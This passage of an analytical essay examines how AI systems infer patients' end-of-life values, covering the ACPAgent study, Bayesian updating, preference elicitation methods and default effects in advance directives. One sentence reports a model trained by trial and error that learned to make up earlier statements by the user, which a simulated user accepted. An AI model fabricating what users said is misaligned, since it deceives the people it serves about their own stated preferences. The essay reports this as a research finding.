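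Five scenarios followed, roughly tracing one cancer patient's decline. In each round, the participant read the scenario, chose for or against CPR and gave a reason. After answering, they clicked a button to see the agent's prediction of their choice, with an explanation of up to 300 words. They said whether they agreed, where the agent had gone wrong and what else it should consider.

The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and learned only through its prompt. Each new prompt contained the participant's current settings, the new scenario, and the choice, reasons and objections from the round just finished. It omitted anything the participant had written before that round, unless they had repeated it or changed a setting to reflect it. The researchers told participants about this limit, but the prompt described GPT-4o as having "long-term memory" and instructed it to "reason cumulatively",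 which it could not do.

In Sim and colleagues' study, nine of the 15 participants changed at least one setting between rounds. Their daily activities hardly changed, but their goals and ratings changed more. The rating for cost fluctuated more than the one for pain, especially after scenarios about money or dependence. P4, a 41-year-old woman, lowered her ratings for both cost and pain from 5 to 1 after the scenario set in a nursing home. She explained that CPR would be a "burdensome life-prolonging measure".

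Participants rejected the agent's recommendation ten times. They usually complained that it had overlooked something, such as their family's feelings, the financial burden or how much recovery they could realistically expect. P5 and P11 then revised their settings for the next round. Others left advice for the agent, asking it to consider lucidity, frailty or their stage of life.

### What the 86.7% counts

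Sim and colleagues report that participants agreed with the agent on 65 of 75 recommendations, or 86.7%. This is an *approval rate*, the share of cases in which a person who has seen the system's answer says that it represents them. In nine of those 65 cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen. The *match rate*, the share of cases in which the prediction equals the choice the person made independently, was therefore 56 of 75, or 74.7%.

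Sim and colleagues take those nine cases as a sign that the agent's reasoning influenced people. Some participants may have sincerely reconsidered, but approval after reading a fluent explanation is weak evidence of what they would have chosen without it.

The individual answers break down as follows:

| Scenario | Chose CPR | Refused CPR | Agent's matches | Matches from giving everyone the majority answer |
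|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatable infection, quick recovery | 12 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Incurable cancer, one to two years to live, still fairly well | 8 | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| Bedbound after chemotherapy | 3 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Frail, in a nursing home, short of money | 6 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Weeks to live, semi-conscious, relatives in dispute | 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **Total** | **32** | **43** | **56** | **53** |

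The last column comes from a rule that uses no personal information. It predicts CPR in the first two scenarios and no CPR in the other three, and it matches 53 of 75 choices, or 70.7%. The rule was chosen with the participants' answers already known, which matters most in the second scenario, where they split eight to seven. Even so, predictions that used all the settings, reasons and objections matched only three more choices. With 15 people, a gap that small could easily be chance.

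The answers also suggest that the agent's predictions came mostly from the participant's previous choice. The prompt included that choice from the second round on, and the agent's new recommendation matched it in 57 of 60 cases. A program that only repeated the previous choice would have predicted the participant's new choice in 43 of those cases, compared with 44 for the agent.

Participants switched between accepting and refusing CPR 17 times, and the agent predicted two of those switches. It did worst in the third scenario, where it correctly predicted the choice of only one of the seven people who switched. P10 switched in each of the last three rounds, and each time the agent recommended what he had chosen the round before. He approved all three recommendations. P13 remarked that the agent "just followed what I want".

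These counts can't show whether GPT-4o copied the previous answer or reached it again by reasoning, and a newer model might do better with the same prompt. But someone with stable priorities will often want CPR after a treatable infection and refuse it when bedbound. The main use of a value model is to predict such changes, and the previous answer alone doesn't help with that.

### The invented patient accepts a treatment

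A value model with explicit weights changes its prediction when the case changes. The invented patient refused six extra months of life at a burden of 5, which left "comfort first" with a probability of 0.83 and "longevity first" with 0.17. Suppose a doctor describes a gentler treatment that would add four months at a burden of 3. Averaging over the two candidates, the model gives her a 35% chance of accepting, so it predicts that she will refuse, but she accepts.

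The old posterior now serves as the prior:

| | Longevity first | Comfort first |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the treatment | 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.1 | 0.2 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.0 |
| Probability of accepting | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Prior × probability of accepting | 0.17 × 0.75 = 0.13 | 0.83 × 0.27 = 0.22 |
| New posterior | 0.13 ÷ 0.35 = 0.37 | 0.22 ÷ 0.35 = 0.63 |

"Comfort first" falls from 0.83 to about 0.63, and every other prediction changes with it. The model's estimated probability that she would accept the harsher treatment she originally refused rises from 0.26 to 0.39.

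If she accepted because she minds burdensome treatment less than her refusal suggested, the model has learned the right thing. But suppose she accepted because, since the first question, her daughter has announced a wedding three months away, and she will probably not live to see it without treatment. Her feelings about comfort and long life have not changed. The model has no term for weddings, so it can account for her acceptance only as a random deviation or as a sign that she wants more time in general, and it shifts toward the second. After the wedding, it will still lean toward prolonging her life, even though her reason for accepting is gone.

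The remedy is another term in the utility:

$$U = w_L L - w_B B + w_E E$$

Here $E$ is 1 if the treatment would get her to the wedding and 0 if it would not. Let $w_E$ be 3 under both candidates, which makes the wedding worth 15 extra months to someone who puts comfort first. The probability of accepting is then 0.88 under "comfort first" and 0.98 under "longevity first". Since she would very likely accept in either case, her acceptance is only weak evidence about which candidate is right, and the probability of "comfort first" drops only from 0.83 to 0.81. After the wedding, $E$ is 0 for every treatment and the predictions return almost to their earlier values.

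The figure of 3 is made up, and a real system would have to learn how much the wedding matters to her. With a smaller value, more of the shift toward "longevity first" would remain. But even a rough value is better than leaving the wedding out, which is the same as setting $w_E$ to zero.

The same mistake can occur in a written profile when a few words are dropped. "She will accept a hard treatment to reach the wedding" easily becomes "She will accept a hard treatment" when a language model condenses it. The prompt for *MAESTRO* (2026), a cinema-booking assistant, requires the model to keep the qualifier when a preference depends on another choice, because dropping it "turns a conditional preference into an unconditional one".

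### Why people disagree with a prediction

The wedding is one of several reasons why a patient might accept a treatment she was expected to refuse. Each calls for a different update:

| Cause | What happened in the patient's case | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | She minds burdens less than her earlier refusal suggested | Shift probability between the candidates, as Bayes' rule does |
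| Missing factor | She wants to be at the wedding | Add the factor and the conditions under which it applies |
| Misread fact | She thought the treatment would cure her | Correct the fact, ask again and disregard the first answer |
| Changed mind | After a month of treatment, she finds it easier to bear than she expected | Rely less on older answers about burden |
| Slip | She pressed the wrong button | Check with her and delete the answer |

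In all five cases the program receives the same input, an unexpected yes. The usual Bayesian update attributes it partly to a wrong weight and partly to random error, in proportions set by the logistic formula. That is a reasonable guess when nobody knows the reason for the yes, but a poor one when the patient is there to ask.

P1, a 45-year-old widow in the ACPAgent study, chose CPR in four of the five scenarios even though she believed it seldom works. She wanted her children to know that somebody had tried, so they would not feel guilty after her death. A model limited to length of life, pain and cost would infer that she badly wants to live longer, and might then predict that she would accept a ventilator or a feeding tube. Her actual reason may or may not apply to those treatments.

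P12's answer depended on her prognosis, which the scenarios left out. She said she would accept CPR if she could assume "I return to normal", and would refuse it if it meant lying in intensive care with a tube until she died. Both answers come from the same values applied to different prognoses, so neither should change her weights. A screenshot of the interface shows another participant rejecting the agent's recommendation because no doctor had brought up the need for CPR. That person may have been answering whether CPR was called for rather than whether they would want it. The agent's instructions could cause the same confusion, since they told GPT-4o to decide whether CPR "would be needed".

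Slips are hard to tell from changes of mind because both contradict earlier answers. Asking again later helps, since only a real change should persist, but the patient must still be able to answer. One participant, P15, recalled that in his mother's last hours he panicked and told the doctor something that went against her wish for a quiet death.

Some answers fit none of the five causes because the question was too coarse. P8 complained that a plain yes or no put him in a difficult spot. His answer was yes with some conditions and no with others, so the system would record more certainty than he had whichever button he pressed.

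Published systems often settle on one interpretation of a disagreement in advance. In *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026), a language model builds profiles of users from records of their activity. When it predicts the wrong activity, it receives a prompt stating that its choice and explanation were mistaken, with instructions to correct the misconceptions and rewrite the profile. The prompt doesn't mention that the profile might have been right and the occasion unusual. *SAGER* (2026), a recommendation system, favors the existing profile by default. Its prompt describes the profile as the product of a long history, which a single new choice "should REFINE". The model may weaken an old preference only when the new choice clearly contradicts it.

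SAGER's caution protects a patient's profile from slips and one-off reasons, but it would also make the profile slow to reflect a real change of mind. ACPAgent, at the other extreme, keeps only the participant's latest choice, as though they had changed their mind about everything in each round.

### Changed minds and old answers

A value model that keeps all the answers needs a rule for how long they stay relevant. Several of ACPAgent's participants expected their answers to become outdated. P2, whose children were grown, thought that parents of young children cling to life in a way she no longer did. P3 said that at 88 he would simply want to go. P2 liked the idea of an agent that would keep her company as she aged and adjust to her, but she was wary of continual learning and still preferred the stability of a fixed legal document.

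Language models can miss a change in a person's preferences even when the record contains it. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 models on 4,245 five-option questions about users whose preferences change over a long history. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8% correct, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. When models were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. That excess is consistent across all 25 models but small, so most of the errors had some other cause. Stronger models have been released since.

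The simplest numerical remedy is to give every answer less weight as it ages. But people rarely change their minds about everything at once, so this also discounts answers that still hold. If a patient finds chemotherapy easier than she feared, her answers about the burden of treatment are out of date, but her wish to stay mentally alert may be as firm as ever.

*PEARL* (2026) proposes more selective forgetting. When a prediction fails, the method makes the model less certain about the weights of the features involved, in proportion to the error. In the patient's case, an unexpected yes to a burdensome treatment would make the model less certain about her weight for burden, so that her next few answers could change that estimate quickly. The estimates of her other weights would not change. In an experiment that inverted users' ratings of chatbot responses, the errors peaked and faded at different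 times for different qualities. For example, errors for safety peaked in the third period and errors for helpfulness in the fourth. This supports PEARL's assumption that a model goes out of date in some respects and not in others.

Selective forgetting still cannot distinguish a change of mind from an exception made for a wedding. In both cases the prediction fails on a burdensome treatment, and the method would reopen the question of how much she minds burdens. That is correct if she has changed her mind, but if the wedding explains her choice, it repeats the earlier mistake on a smaller scale.

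### Editing the inferences in words

One way to find out which reason applies is to show the person what the system has concluded and let them correct it, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did in experiments on moral dilemmas and films. Participants saw the model's guesses three at a time, as statements such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity". Some could only keep or remove each statement, while others could move it along a five-step scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

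The program converted these responses into numbers and averaged them into a vector $\bar\theta$, with one entry for each of ten dimensions. It then looked for the weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$-\sum_t \log P(\text{choice}_t \mid \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

The sum is large when the weights explain the person's choices badly. The term with $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. The term with $\mu$ pulls them toward what the person said about themselves, and a larger $\mu$ makes those statements count more relative to the choices. In Bayesian terms, $\bar\theta$ is the center of a prior that the person helped to set.

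How much the corrections improved accuracy depended heavily on $\mu$. The gains in the published headline results come from settings that the researchers selected after the experiment, using some participants to choose them and others to test them. During the experiment itself, the program ran with more cautious settings that stayed closer to people's statements. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with learning from the choices alone:

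| Type of correction | Dilemmas, settings chosen afterwards | Dilemmas, original settings | Films, settings chosen afterwards | Films, original settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Change the strength | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

With the original settings, only the 1.8-point gain was statistically significant. A hospital that adopted the method would therefore need a pilot study to find out how much to trust what patients say about themselves. Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot of about 50 people for each new domain. The corrections helped most after the first few choices, and by the end of the 20 choices the model without them performed nearly as well. The early benefit is useful in medicine, where a tired patient may answer only a handful of questions.

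Removing a statement does not make the program disregard the choice behind it. Suppose the invented patient accepts the treatment because of the wedding, sees "You value longer life" and removes it. She means that this choice was not about longer life. The program records a zero for that dimension, which pulls the weight on longer life toward indifference, but it still counts the choice as evidence for a higher weight. It cannot set the choice aside and keep its earlier estimate. She also could not add the wedding, because the ten dimensions were fixed before the experiment began.

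Editing a profile also works only if the profile controls the predictions, and sometimes it barely does. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) re-examined a recommendation system that summarizes a user's reviews in a readable profile and predicts ratings from it. They rewrote a profile to describe a fan of crime thrillers instead of romantic comedies, then had the system rate 330 films, split equally among romance, action and crime. The predicted ratings rose by 0.07 points on average, and the increase did not differ significantly between genres. Crime films' share of the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%.

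Mamie and van den Bergh attribute this to how the system was trained. It had learned to predict the ratings people gave to films they had already chosen to watch, and it used the profile mainly to estimate how generous a person's ratings are overall. In a further test, it had to pick out a film the user liked from among 99 others, and it did no better than chance when given titles and descriptions. A general-purpose language model that reads a patient's profile in its prompt would probably respond more strongly to edits, but the patient could not tell from the profile whether it had. Developers can test this by changing one statement and checking that the relevant predictions change while the others stay the same.

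### Inferring preferences from corrections

Other systems try to work out the reason for a correction without asking the user. Much of this research uses writing tasks, in which a language model drafts a summary or an email and learns from what the user does with it. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) is an early method of this kind. It first completes the task using the preferences it has inferred so far. It then compares the result with the user's own version and asks a language model which missing preference would explain the difference. It tries again with the revised preferences, up to three times for each example.

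PREDICT also splits compound preferences into parts, so that one mistaken part doesn't affect the rest. It scores each part against the user's earlier texts, from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong confirmation), and deletes any part whose average score is below 0.25. This check needs at least two examples, which gives some protection against learning from a one-off mistake. But it could also delete a genuine reason that applied only once, such as the wedding.

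Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues scored the systems on a scale where a system that knows nothing about the user gets 0 and one given the user's true preferences gets 100. On the writing tasks, PREDICT beat CIPHER, the leading earlier method, by 41 points. Repeating the try-and-compare step added 9 points, averaged over all the tasks. Checking against earlier texts added 1.6 to 7 points, depending on the task, and splitting preferences into parts made no clear difference to writing quality.

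However, a much simpler method did about as well as PREDICT on emails and better on summaries. It gave the language model the user's earlier texts as examples, with no list of inferred preferences. Combining the two methods worked best, which is a reason for a medical system to keep a patient's original answers and objections in the prompt alongside any profile made from them.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also changed how the user gave feedback. In the earlier version of the task, the user edited the system's draft, and the draft influenced what the user wrote, so they had the user write a separate version from scratch. Participants in the ACPAgent study similarly chose before seeing the recommendation. This order was necessary to count the nine approvals that contradicted the person's own choice.

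In all of PREDICT's writing experiments, though, GPT-4o played the user. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested simplified versions of such methods, first with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 people, each of whom adapted ten summaries for children or for busy managers. One method showed the model past edits, and the other kept a running list of inferred preferences. After a single round of feedback from simulated users, both methods beat a system that learned nothing. With people, showing the model past edits brought no significant improvement over the session. Keeping a list did bring a significant improvement, but only eight people were in that group, and all of them seemed to have corrected the summaries by simply cutting sentences, which Gröner and Chiou regard as a possible sign of fatigue.

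The inferred preferences often had too little detail to be useful. One correctly recorded that the user had shortened the summary significantly, but it gave no target length, and later summaries were no shorter. The lists contained very little about which parts people had removed or why. A patient's unexpected yes provides even less information, since there is no edited text to compare with the original. A system will have to ask to find out about the wedding.

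## Which questions to ask, and how the asking changes the answers

The patient would probably mention the wedding if asked an open question, such as what she is looking forward to this year, but not if asked to rate comfort from 1 to 10. A sick person has the strength to answer only a limited number of questions, so a developer has to choose which ones to ask. The wording and layout of a question can also change the answer.

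### Question formats

| Format | Example | What the answer reveals | What it demands of the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | How important is mental alertness, from 1 to 10? | What matters to her, but not how much of one thing she would give up for another | A few seconds |
| Rated trade-off | How many extra months would make up for one more point of burden? | The exchange rate itself | Arithmetic with quantities she has never had to compare |
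| Paired choice | Six more months with this treatment, or none without it? | Whether her exchange rate lies above or below a certain value | Keeping two options in mind, then a one-word answer |
| Full dilemma | A page about a stroke, a prognosis and a divided family | How her priorities combine in a realistic case, but not which detail decided it | Reading and imagining something frightening |
| Open question | What worries you most about being in the hospital? | Reasons and concerns that nobody thought to list | Talking or writing at length |

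The quickest answers to give are often the hardest to use. Asking about a full dilemma comes closest to a real decision, but a yes or no answer needs a follow-up question. One participant in the ACPAgent study, for example, would have accepted or refused CPR depending on the prognosis, which the scenarios left out.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, asked people how mentally demanding they found different ways of describing their preferences. Participants generally found it easier to answer a chatbot's questions than to write a paragraph, especially when the questions were yes-or-no or asked them to judge an example. They were online volunteers with five minutes to spare, so the study doesn't show how demanding a patient with a fever would find the same tasks.

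The best format also changes during a conversation. In a small study of recommendation chatbots, *When and How to Ask* (2026), people mostly preferred questions about general attributes to questions about specific items early on. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues trained a model to follow that order. They removed facts from complete profiles of people's film tastes, starting with the most specific, and trained the model to ask the question that would restore each missing fact, so it learned to ask about genres before directors. A medical interview could likewise start with what makes a day worth living and ask about ventilators later. But people differ in how they like to be asked, and *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) reports that reactions to questions varied more from person to person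 than from task to task.

### Expected information gain

Once a value model has the form of a probability distribution, a program can calculate how much it should expect to learn from a question before asking it. The calculation uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

$$H[P] = -\sum_D P(D)\log_2 P(D)$$

A yes-or-no answer that could equally well go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0. The *expected information gain* of a question $q$ is

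$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H\big[P(D \mid q)\big] - \sum_w P(w)\,H\big[P(D \mid w, q)\big]$$

The first term is the current uncertainty about the answer $D$. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the person's weights $w$ were known. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the weights, which is the part an answer can reduce.

Before the invented patient had answered any questions, "longevity first" and "comfort first" each had a probability of 0.5. For the treatment that adds 6 months at a burden of 5, the chance of a yes is 0.82 under "longevity first" and 0.14 under "comfort first", or 0.48 on average. The entropy of the answer is therefore almost exactly 1 bit. If the program knew which candidate was right, the remaining entropy would be 0.69 bits under "longevity first" or 0.59 under "comfort first", an average of 0.64. The question therefore has an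 expected gain of 0.36 bits, a little over a third of the 1 bit needed to settle which candidate is right.

| Treatment in the question | Chance of yes, longevity first | Chance of yes, comfort first | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, burden 5 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 12 months, burden 1 | 0.997 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Half a month, burden 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.004 |
| 12 months, burden 10 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.77 |

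The second question is a poor one because both value models predict that the patient would accept a year of life in exchange for giving up almost nothing. The third is also poor. Its answer is very hard to predict, but so little is at stake that knowing the patient's priorities perfectly would make it only slightly easier. A program that looked only for the most uncertain answer would rate the third question as highly as the first.

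The fourth question scores best because the logistic formula assumes that people answer more consistently when the options differ more in utility. This assumption may be wrong for a question about a year of life at the worst possible burden, which a frightened patient could find the hardest of the four. If tiredness made her answers less consistent, effectively halving all her weights, the expected gain from the first question would fall from 0.36 to 0.11 bits.

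The formula also doesn't measure whether a question might uncover something that neither candidate includes, such as the wedding. A system that chooses questions by expected information gain still needs some open questions to find such things.

### How language models choose questions

The simplest approach is to tell a language model to ask good questions. Li and colleagues did this with GPT-4 in 2023, in an early test of what they call generative elicitation. They divided 388 people among three tasks: recommending articles, checking email addresses and judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. In one version, the model invented borderline cases for the person to judge. In another, it asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether stealing is acceptable if you can afford the bread but the store is closed. In a third, it asked open questions. After up to five minutes of questions,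 GPT-4 predicted the person's answers to new cases.

On all three tasks, yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than a paragraph the person had written about their preferences, although the bread task had too few participants to rule out chance. The written paragraphs could be misleading. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A patient who writes "no machines" may likewise accept dialysis.

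In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) added the calculation of expected information gain. They tested it mainly on the game of 20 Questions, where the program has to identify, for example, a celebrity. At each turn, the language model lists a varied set of people who might be the answer, and the program discards those who conflict with earlier answers. This step is necessary because GPT-4o-mini still suggested Rosa Parks after learning that the person was male. The model then proposes about 15 questions and estimates how likely each answer would be for each remaining person. The program computes the expected gain of every question and asks the one with the highest.

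With this method, GPT-4o identified 86 of 100 celebrities, compared with 45 when the researchers only prompted it to ask informative questions. When it was given the same kind of candidate questions but had to judge which was most informative, it identified 50. Much of the improvement therefore came from explicitly calculating how informative each question was.

Choudhury and colleagues found it harder to infer a person's preferences than to guess a celebrity. They had a model ask five multiple-choice questions about someone's taste in films and then recommend ten. Their method produced better recommendations than plain prompting, but by a smaller margin than in the guessing game. Choosing the question with the most uncertain answer brought no improvement. They give the example of a question about ice cream, whose answer is hard to predict but reveals nothing about the person's taste in films.

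A program can also use what it knows about other people. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system for users with no history. CAPE first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. If a new user rejects a conversational tone, CAPE infers that they probably want formal definitions and asks about those next. It asks five questions, then predicts the user's whole profile, including preferences it never asked about.

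CAPE's score runs from 0%, for a response that ignores the user's preferences, to 100%, for one written with full knowledge of them. CAPE averaged 80.8% across four subjects, compared with 68.5% for a language model trained by trial and error to ask questions. But giving everyone the average user's preferences, without asking anything, scored about 75.5%, so five questions added roughly five points. Careful selection accounted for only part of that gain, since six random questions did as well as five selected ones. Knowing which preferences go together mattered most. Without that knowledge, the system barely improved on using the average user's preferences, however many questions it asked.

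One of the four subjects was medicine, but the preferences were about how to explain an answer, such as how much detail to give, rather than which treatment to have. A version for treatment choices would need complete profiles from many patients, similar to the survey that Rid and Wendler proposed for the PPP. Some of the objections to the PPP would also apply. If a patient refuses a ventilator, the system might infer that she would refuse dialysis because other people who refused a ventilator also refused dialysis.

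### What simulated users leave out

A language model played the user in the tests of both BED-LLM and CAPE. In the film test, it answered from a written profile of someone's tastes. As with the writing tasks, such results may not carry over to people. When Li and colleagues tried replacing their participants with GPT-4 playing invented characters, the substitutes worked well for articles and email addresses but not for moral judgments, which are closer to decisions about life support.

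Simulated users can also be too agreeable. Bose and colleagues found that, with a cooperative simulated user, the model trained by trial and error learned to make up earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them. Some real patients might accept them too, but many would object.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used real answers from American and British respondents to the World Values Survey. Its program chooses the question expected to reveal most about a person's other answers, and stops when the best remaining question would reveal less than a set fraction of what the first one was expected to reveal. It stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the improvement that came from using all the answers. A shorter interview may also bring better answers, because people answer less carefully as a survey goes on. But the program looked up answers people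 had already given in another interview, so the experiment could not show whether they would have answered differently if asked in the program's order.

Neither method can show whether asking a question creates the preference it is meant to measure, because the simulated user's profile and the survey respondent's answer both exist before the first question is asked. A patient who has never thought about feeding tubes may have no preference about them before being asked.

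### Preferences made up on the spot

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets of similar value. One gave a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but, when asked to name a selling price for each, put a higher price on the risky one. Their apparent preference depended on whether they were choosing or pricing. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever the question brings to mind. A patient's choices between pairs of options could conflict with their ratings of trade-offs in the same way.

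Preselected answers can change the goals patients choose for their medical care. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues randomly gave 132 seriously ill patients an advance directive with comfort-oriented care already checked, one with life-extending care already checked, or a standard form. Patients could change a checked answer. According to The Decision Lab's *How defaults increased comfort-oriented end-of-life care by 16%*, 77% of patients given the comfort default kept it, while 61% of those given the standard form chose comfort. Of the patients given the life-extension default, 57% kept it. Medical Xpress' *'Default' options influence patient choices in advance care directive* (2013) reports that all three groups were equally satisfied with their planning, so asking patients whether they were happy with the result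 would not have revealed the effect.

Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, ran a similar experiment with 179 patients with advanced cancer at a Chinese hospital. They also varied which option came first:

| Form | Patients choosing life extension |
|---|---|
| Life extension first and already checked | 66.0% |
| Life extension first, nothing checked | 37.2% |
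| Comfort first, nothing checked | 58.1% |
| Comfort first and already checked | 32.6% |

The checked box clearly made a difference, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Checking life extension raised its share by 29 points over the blank form with the same order, but by only 8 points over the other blank form. Ye and colleagues had expected more patients to choose whatever came first, but here fewer did. They conclude that order did not affect the overall goal of care. With 43 patients per blank form, the gap between the two forms may be chance. Order did seem to matter for palliative care, which more patients accepted when it came first.

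Both teams take the default effect as a sign that many patients have no deep-seated preference about such care. Patients may instead have treated the checked box as a doctor's recommendation and sensibly followed it. Either way, a value model should not count a box left checked as strong evidence of how much the patient wants comfort. Still, many patients in both experiments rejected the defaults.

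A language model that suggests an answer creates a default too. In the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the scale for correcting an inference had a level already selected, and some people may have kept that level because it was preselected. A program that asks patients to approve its guesses will probably get more agreement than one that leaves the scale blank.

Li and colleagues found no sign that talking to GPT-4 shifted people's preferences. In their final judgments, people whom the model had questioned answered yes at a similar rate to people who had written their own paragraph. This is evidence against a general push in one direction, but the rates could still have matched if the questions had moved some people toward yes and others toward no.

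### The same question on another day

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people give the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. Participants decided which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared repeatedly, sometimes with the patients' left and right positions swapped and their details reordered.

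In the larger of the two studies, with 82 participants, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time when one patient was clearly the better candidate, but only 86% to 88% of the time when the pair was controversial. One controversial pair was a patient who would gain 25 years of life and another who would gain 20 but had waited longer and would be able to work more. Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer in roughly 10% to 18% of controversial cases. Few of these departures can have been slips, because participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

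The kidney decisions concerned strangers, so the percentages may not apply to choices about one's own care. But answers were less stable when people found the decision difficult, and a question that separates two plausible value models will often be difficult. This is a problem for any method that looks for informative questions. The best question in the earlier table, a year of life at the worst burden, scores 0.77 bits only if the patient would give the same answer nearly every time.

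### Wanting resuscitation because it seems to work

A patient's answer can be stable and still rest on a mistake. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, analyzed a national survey of 1,469 people in Switzerland aged 58 and over. Respondents said whether they would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. They also estimated the chance that a 70-year-old in Switzerland who receives CPR outside a hospital will survive until discharge, which is actually below 8%.

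Only 9.3% of respondents chose the correct range, 0 to 25%. Random guessing among the four ranges would have been right 25% of the time, so most people were mistaken rather than just uninformed. CPR was wanted by 65.2% of respondents. Those who knew the odds were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse it than those who did not, after adjustment for age, health, education and other characteristics.

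The survey can't establish that the mistaken belief caused the preference, because people who had already decided against CPR may have read more about it. But Meier and colleagues cite earlier studies in which staff told patients the chances of survival before asking, and most then did not want CPR. Such a mistaken belief could have a large effect on a value model. If a respondent thinks CPR usually works, a yes may mean only that they want to live if the odds are good. A system that assumes they know the true odds would infer that they want to be kept alive almost no matter what.

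*Framing*, the choice of words for the same facts or options, may have led more people to say yes to resuscitation. The survey asked people to choose between being resuscitated and not being resuscitated, without mentioning comfort care. Meier and colleagues suspect that some people thought doctors would abandon them if they refused.

### Remedies and their limits

The most promising remedy is to give people the facts before asking, then check that they have understood. An interviewer could ask the patient to say in her own words what CPR would probably achieve, and ask whether she wants it only once she has the odds roughly right. But this works only for the illnesses someone thought to explain. The interviewer also has to choose how to word the explanation, and "8 in 100 survive" may leave a different impression from "92 in 100 die".

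Telling patients to think harder seems to help less. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, a randomized trial with seriously ill hospital patients, compared patients who had to answer on instinct with others encouraged to deliberate. The two groups' preferences about life support did not differ across four scenarios. Some patients may have had firm views that they would have expressed under either instruction. Deliberation may also do little for people who lack the relevant facts or have no firm views to consult.

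Developers can leave every box unchecked and vary the order of the options. Some option still has to come first, and the effects of order can't average out with a single patient as they could across a group. Asking about the same trade-off in two formats, or again a few days later, gives more direct evidence about her. If she gives the same answer each time, the program can treat it as reliable. If not, it can lower its estimate of how consistently she answers and make less confident predictions. But each repeated question takes energy she could have used for a new one, so it makes sense to repeat only the questions that a later treatment decision is likely to depend on.

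If a person gives two conflicting answers and the interviewer asks which one she stands by, her reply may also depend on how the interviewer asks. The system should therefore store the exact wording of the question, the order of the options and any suggested answer with her reply.

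## Predicting choices in medical situations never discussed

A value model can fit every answer a patient has given and still be wrong about her next choice. If two factors always occurred together in the cases she judged, we can't tell from her answers which of them she cared about, and her next illness may involve one without the other.

### Pain or dependence

So far, the invented patient's value model has had a single term for the burden of treatment. Suppose her later answers have settled that she puts comfort first, with weights of 0.2 for each extra month and 0.6 for each point of burden. But "burden" has covered both pain and dependence on other people for washing, dressing and eating. In every treatment her doctor described, a burden of 5 meant 5 points of pain and 5 points of dependence. Giving each its own weight changes the utility to

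$$U = 0.2L - w_P P - w_D D$$

where $P$ is pain and $D$ is dependence. When the two are equal, only the sum of their weights affects the result, so any pair of weights that adds up to 0.6 fits her answers equally well. One such pair, "avoids pain", has $w_P = 0.5$ and $w_D = 0.1$. Another, "avoids dependence", has the same numbers the other way round.

Then she breaks her hip. Rehabilitation would add 5 points of pain and remove 5 points of dependence, with no effect on how long she lives.

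| Chance that she accepts | Avoids pain | Avoids dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, pain 5, dependence 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 months, pain 3, dependence 3 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Rehabilitation: 5 more pain, 5 less dependence | 0.12 | 0.88 |

If the two candidates start with equal probabilities, those probabilities stay equal however many of the old cases she judges, because Bayes' rule shifts probability only when the candidates disagree about how likely an answer is. Averaging over both candidates gives a predicted 50% chance that she accepts rehabilitation, which correctly reflects that her answers don't show whether she would.

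A person's answers can fit more than one written profile. For example, "She turns down painful treatment" and "She turns down treatment that would leave her relying on others" could summarize the same answers equally well. A language model that writes the first will probably predict that she would refuse painful rehabilitation, while one that writes the second will probably predict that she would accept it. Someone who reads only one of these profiles would have no reason to suspect that the other fits just as well.

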